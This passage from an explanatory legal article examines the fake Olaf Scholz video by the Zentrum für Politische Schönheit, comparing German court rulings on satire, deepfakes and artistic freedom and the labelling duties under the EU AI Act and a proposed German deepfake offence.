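The satirist Marc-Uwe Kling, author of *The Kangaroo Chronicles*, went much further with a petition to ban all deepfakes of real people. Such a ban would cover the Scholz video whatever its message. The law firm JUN Legal (2025), which wrote a policy paper in response, notes that the petition stresses how hard such fakes are to recognise.

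The digital industry association BVDW (2024) uses the video as an example of the harm deliberate misinformation can do in politics, without mentioning in the passage that artists made it.

There is no documented AfD statement on the video, nor a clear position from the conservative press. Both took a side in a later dispute involving a right-wing satirist and an altered photograph of a minister.

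### Hyperrealism

ZPS has called its method hyperrealism since 2014. The group has run a child rescue programme in the name of the Family Ministry, a school competition in the name of the conservative CSU and a search for stolen army weapons in the name of the Defence Ministry. It describes the results as deceptively real institutions, often "as they should be, as they could be". The video presents Scholz in the same way, as the chancellor the group thinks he should or could be. Viewers who are deceived briefly believe that the government has decided to act against the AfD, then find out that it has not.

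This description comes from *Grundrechtsschutz für politische Aktionskunst*, a legal opinion by two law professors, Fischer-Lescano and Hanschmann (2022). They wrote it about the flyer action, after police had seized a laptop and a phone in a search for evidence that ZPS had falsified data. The opinion, which ZPS publishes on its website, is a case for the defence, but it relies heavily on rulings of the Federal Constitutional Court.

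That court uses several concepts of art. A work can qualify because it gives free creative form to experience, because it belongs to a recognised genre, or because people can keep finding new meanings in it. None of these requires the audience to notice that the work is art. Fischer-Lescano and Hanschmann compare a fake website to a ready-made, an everyday object that an artist declares to be art. In their view, a single act need not be recognisable as artistic if it belongs to a larger work. Political intent does not remove a work's protection as art.

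They then argue that a court has to judge the whole work by standards suited to its genre. If a work has several possible meanings, the court should prefer one that breaks no criminal law. It must also ask whether its decision would deter other artists.

For the Scholz video, this approach would mean considering Lindner's absurd apology on the website, the gift offers and the cube outside the Chancellery. Engleitner describes how the court weighed features of the two videos, but doesn't mention any of the surrounding material. ZPS therefore has a reasonable complaint that the court judged only part of the work. But ZPS itself released that part on social media, where many people would see nothing else.

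In the opinion, Fischer-Lescano and Hanschmann also insist that courts name precisely which constitutional interest outweighs artistic freedom. They quote the former constitutional judge Ernst-Gottfried Mahrenholz, who warned that phrases such as a "functioning state order" can mean anything and would always outweigh the artwork. This is a harder problem for the injunction, because "trust in the government's public relations work" comes close to such a phrase.

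The government could appeal to a more specific interest. Voters can hold it to account only if they can find out what it has done, and whether it has applied to ban an opposition party is among the most important facts for them to know. Put this way, the interest belongs more to the public than to the government, and it seems strong enough to weigh against a work of art.

Unlike the video, which addressed the entire country, the flyer action did not raise this problem. ZPS deceived AfD branches that wanted to hire a delivery firm, and according to Fischer-Lescano and Hanschmann, it charged them nothing and offered to return the flyers.

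The opinion treats even hostile remarks by officials as a possible interference with artistic freedom. By that standard, the government's post calling the video manipulative would need justification. The claim is plausible, since taz reported in December 2022 that the Cologne Administrative Court had barred the Federal Agency for Civic Education from accusing ZPS of divisiveness.

### Must satire be recognisable?

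An earlier Berlin ruling, which Fischer-Lescano and Hanschmann quote, was more favorable to hyperrealism. In 2018 ZPS put up a website, "Soko Chemnitz", that posed as a police page and displayed pictures of people at a far-right demonstration. The Berlin Regional Court accepted it as art even though, as the court noted, visitors who had not seen through it would learn that it was art only when they made the phone call the action encouraged.

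Visitors to the website made the discovery by following its instructions. The Scholz video also directed viewers to a website, where some would have understood the joke, but the announcement was complete without that visit. A viewer could stop watching, believe the announcement and never see anything that contradicted it.

The argument for requiring satire to be recognisable is that otherwise any forger who was caught could claim to have been joking. A party that faked its opponent's resignation on the eve of an election could use this defence, and a court would have to decide the case on the forger's motives. An objective test of what viewers can see is easier to apply and treats all political camps alike.

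One objection to requiring that satire be recognisable to an average viewer is that audiences differ in what they recognise, so artists would have to cater to people who don't know their work. Such a rule would also favour broad caricature over subtler satire.

Recognisability works better as one factor to weigh than as a definition of art, because such a definition would exclude hoaxes and much performance art, which have been recognised genres for decades. A convincing fake affects the public's knowledge of what the government has done, especially if it concerns a serious and plausible act, while a fake that nobody believes has little effect. According to Engleitner, the Berlin court used recognisability in roughly this way.

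### The Cologne and Bamberg cases

In March 2018, the Cologne Regional Court considered another ZPS work, its action against Höcke. According to the ZPS's summary of the ruling, the court held that art aims at a "more real reality" and that courts must judge it by artistic standards. The court took the exaggerated costumes of the "spies" as a sign that the surveillance was staged.

The court upheld the ban on pictures of Höcke inside his home but lifted the ban on aerial pictures of the house. The aerial pictures intruded less on his privacy, and they showed how close the memorial stood to the house, which was the core of the action.

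A useful way to weigh such a work is to compare how much the disputed part contributes to it with how badly that part affects the other side. In the Scholz video, the imitated voice contributes almost everything. It reveals nothing private about Scholz, who appears as a public official. The harm lies in the false impression, which the Cologne court did not have to address.

The Bamberg case is closer on that point. On 28 February 2024, two weeks after the Berlin injunction, David Bendels, editor of the right-wing *Deutschland-Kurier*, posted an altered photograph of Interior Minister Nancy Faeser. The original showed her holding a sign that read "We remember" for Holocaust Remembrance Day, which was changed to "I hate freedom of expression" in the version he posted.

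The local court first fined Bendels 210 days' income without a trial, and he objected, according to Euronews (2025). After the trial, the court convicted him of defaming a politician and gave him a seven-month suspended sentence. In AG Bamberg's judgment, *Verleumdung der Bundesinnenministerin durch ein verändertes Foto* (2025), the court reasoned that an impartial average viewer could take the picture for real and would miss at a glance that the lettering was at a slightly wrong angle. It explicitly excluded regular followers of the account, who might be used to satirical alterations. The court held that artistic freedom did not apply at all because the average viewer could not recognise any satire.

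That goes further than the Berlin court, which assumed that the video might be art. The Bamberg Regional Court later acquitted Bendels, on 14 January 2026, and the presiding judge considered the post protected expression in its overall context, according to The European Conservative's *German Court Acquits Journalist Following Satirical Political Meme Conviction*. The prosecution had appealed for a longer sentence of eight months, but eventually also asked for an acquittal.

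In *Strafverfahren gegen …………… Teil 1*, Dierkes (2026), an AfD member of the Bavarian parliament, asked why prosecutors had ever brought a case over a post about Faeser. The justice ministry replied that they had not sufficiently considered the Constitutional Court's standards. It said that under those standards the post could not reasonably be read as a false statement of fact and was more likely a criticism of Faeser's policies. Dierkes thought any lawyer could easily have seen that the post was not defamation. Anyone who agrees should at least hesitate to call the Scholz video plain disinformation.

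The acquittal helps ZPS only to a degree. A minister is unlikely to hold up a sign saying that she hates free speech, so the wording itself points to criticism. Scholz's announcement of an application to the Federal Constitutional Court contains nothing absurd, so it reads as criticism of his inaction only to someone who already knows that he never made the announcement.

The type of case also matters. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a court must rule out plausible harmless readings of an ambiguous statement before punishing the speaker, but can expect the speaker to make the meaning clear when it only forbids repeating the statement. Bendels faced a criminal conviction and ZPS an order about future publication, so the Berlin injunction could be right even though the Bamberg conviction was wrong.

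### What a label would cost

If the speaker can be expected to clarify, the clarification has to reach viewers during the video to be enough, because the court objected to the impression they get while watching.

| Disclosure | Who would learn that the speech is invented | Would it satisfy the court? | Cost to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later statement by ZPS | People who follow the news or the group | Probably not | Almost none |
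| Credit to the makers at the start | Viewers who know ZPS | No, the court found it insufficient | Small |
| Notice at the end | Viewers who watch to the end | Doubtful | Small |
| Permanent label stating that Scholz never gave the speech | Nearly everyone, including viewers of most extracts | Very likely | The moment of belief |

Hyperrealism works best with a later reveal, because it depends on viewers first believing the work and then being disappointed. A later reveal also leaves the most people deceived. A permanent label would solve the legal problem, but viewers would no longer go from belief to disappointment.

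A labelled video could have used the same script, made the same demand and drawn the same contrast between the fake chancellor and the real one. Reinhardt knew that the speech was fake and disliked the whole campaign, but he still found the fake chancellor more eloquent, which is very nearly the comparison ZPS wanted.

A version that nobody could mistake for a real speech would probably have had a much smaller audience. Much of the news was about the government's alarm and the platform blocks, and both depended on the chance that somebody might believe the speech. A smaller audience is a real loss for a group that wants to force a subject onto the agenda. That loss is a weaker argument in court, because artistic freedom protects the making and showing of a work but does not guarantee it publicity.

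### The labelling duty in the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake, except for purely personal purposes, to disclose that the content is artificially generated or manipulated. On the Act's timetable, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It did not cover the 2023 video, but a remake would have to comply.

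Article 50(4) has a lighter rule for deepfakes that form part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work. Their makers must still disclose that the work contains a deepfake, but they may do so in a way that does not spoil the work's display or enjoyment.

The first version would fail under either rule because it had no notice. The re-uploaded version would probably fail too, because its opening credit named the makers without mentioning that AI had produced the voice. Article 50(5) also requires clear disclosure by the time a person first encounters the content, so disclosure by ZPS at the end of the speech or in the next day's papers would be too late.

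ZPS probably could not use the lighter rule. The word "evidently" raises the same question as in the Berlin case, and a work designed to pass for a government address is not evidently satirical. ZPS could instead argue that the lips gave the fake away at once. The Act defines a deepfake as content that would falsely appear authentic or truthful, so an obvious fake needs no label. But this argument would be hard to make because the group describes its method as deceptively real.

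The lighter rule better suits cases such as a convincing fake chancellor in a feature film or a television satire show, where viewers can tell what they are watching from the setting, which hyperrealism deliberately removes.

A breach can lead to a fine, but the Act does not entitle the government to have the video deleted. A correct label would not protect ZPS from claims under other laws, including those based on the right to a name. But a notice clear enough for Article 50 would probably also have prevented the impression that concerned the Berlin court.

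### The proposed deepfake offence

The Bundesrat also proposed making some deepfakes a crime under a new section 201b of the Criminal Code, first in 2024 and again in 2025 after the Bundestag's term ended early. According to Teichmann's *Strafrechtlicher Persönlichkeitsschutz vor Deepfakes* (2025), the 2024 draft would set a prison term of up to two years, or five in serious cases, for distributing realistic AI-manipulated images or sound that violate the rights of the person shown. It makes exceptions for legitimate interests such as art, science and satire.

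To bring a case over the Scholz video under section 201b, a prosecutor would first have to identify an individual victim, since the injunction protected only the government's name. Scholz would have an arguable case, because German courts have long held that attributing invented statements to someone can violate their personality rights. ZPS would then invoke the exception for art, and a criminal court would have to weigh Scholz's rights against the group's. The Bamberg acquittal suggests that the court should be cautious about convicting.

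The draft covers this kind of video better than it covers many of the fakes that cause the most distress. Härtlein (2025), in *Regulierung von Deepfakes vor dem Hintergrund des § 201b StGB-E*, finds it compatible with EU law but criticises its restriction to deception, which leaves out important abuses in people's intimate lives. A pornographic deepfake can humiliate its victim even if everyone knows it is fake. Härtlein proposes a broader offence on the French model. France's general offence covers fakes whose artificial origin is neither obvious nor stated, so satirists can avoid it by clearly labelling their work.

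The federal cabinet approved a separate bill on digital violence on 7 October 2026. According to the Bundesregierung's *Kabinett beschließt besseren Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt* (2026), the bill is meant to close gaps in the criminal law, and it covers deepfakes among other subjects. It is unclear whether the bill adopts the Bundesrat's section 201b or its exception for art. The bill is unlikely to have passed both chambers by early December, so the gaps in the law are probably still open.

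Köver (2026) reports in *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* that Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig had added an offence for fake accounts and a right to have criminal content deleted. The fake-account offence would probably not affect the Scholz video, because ZPS seems to have posted it from its own account. The right to deletion would apply only if the video were criminal.
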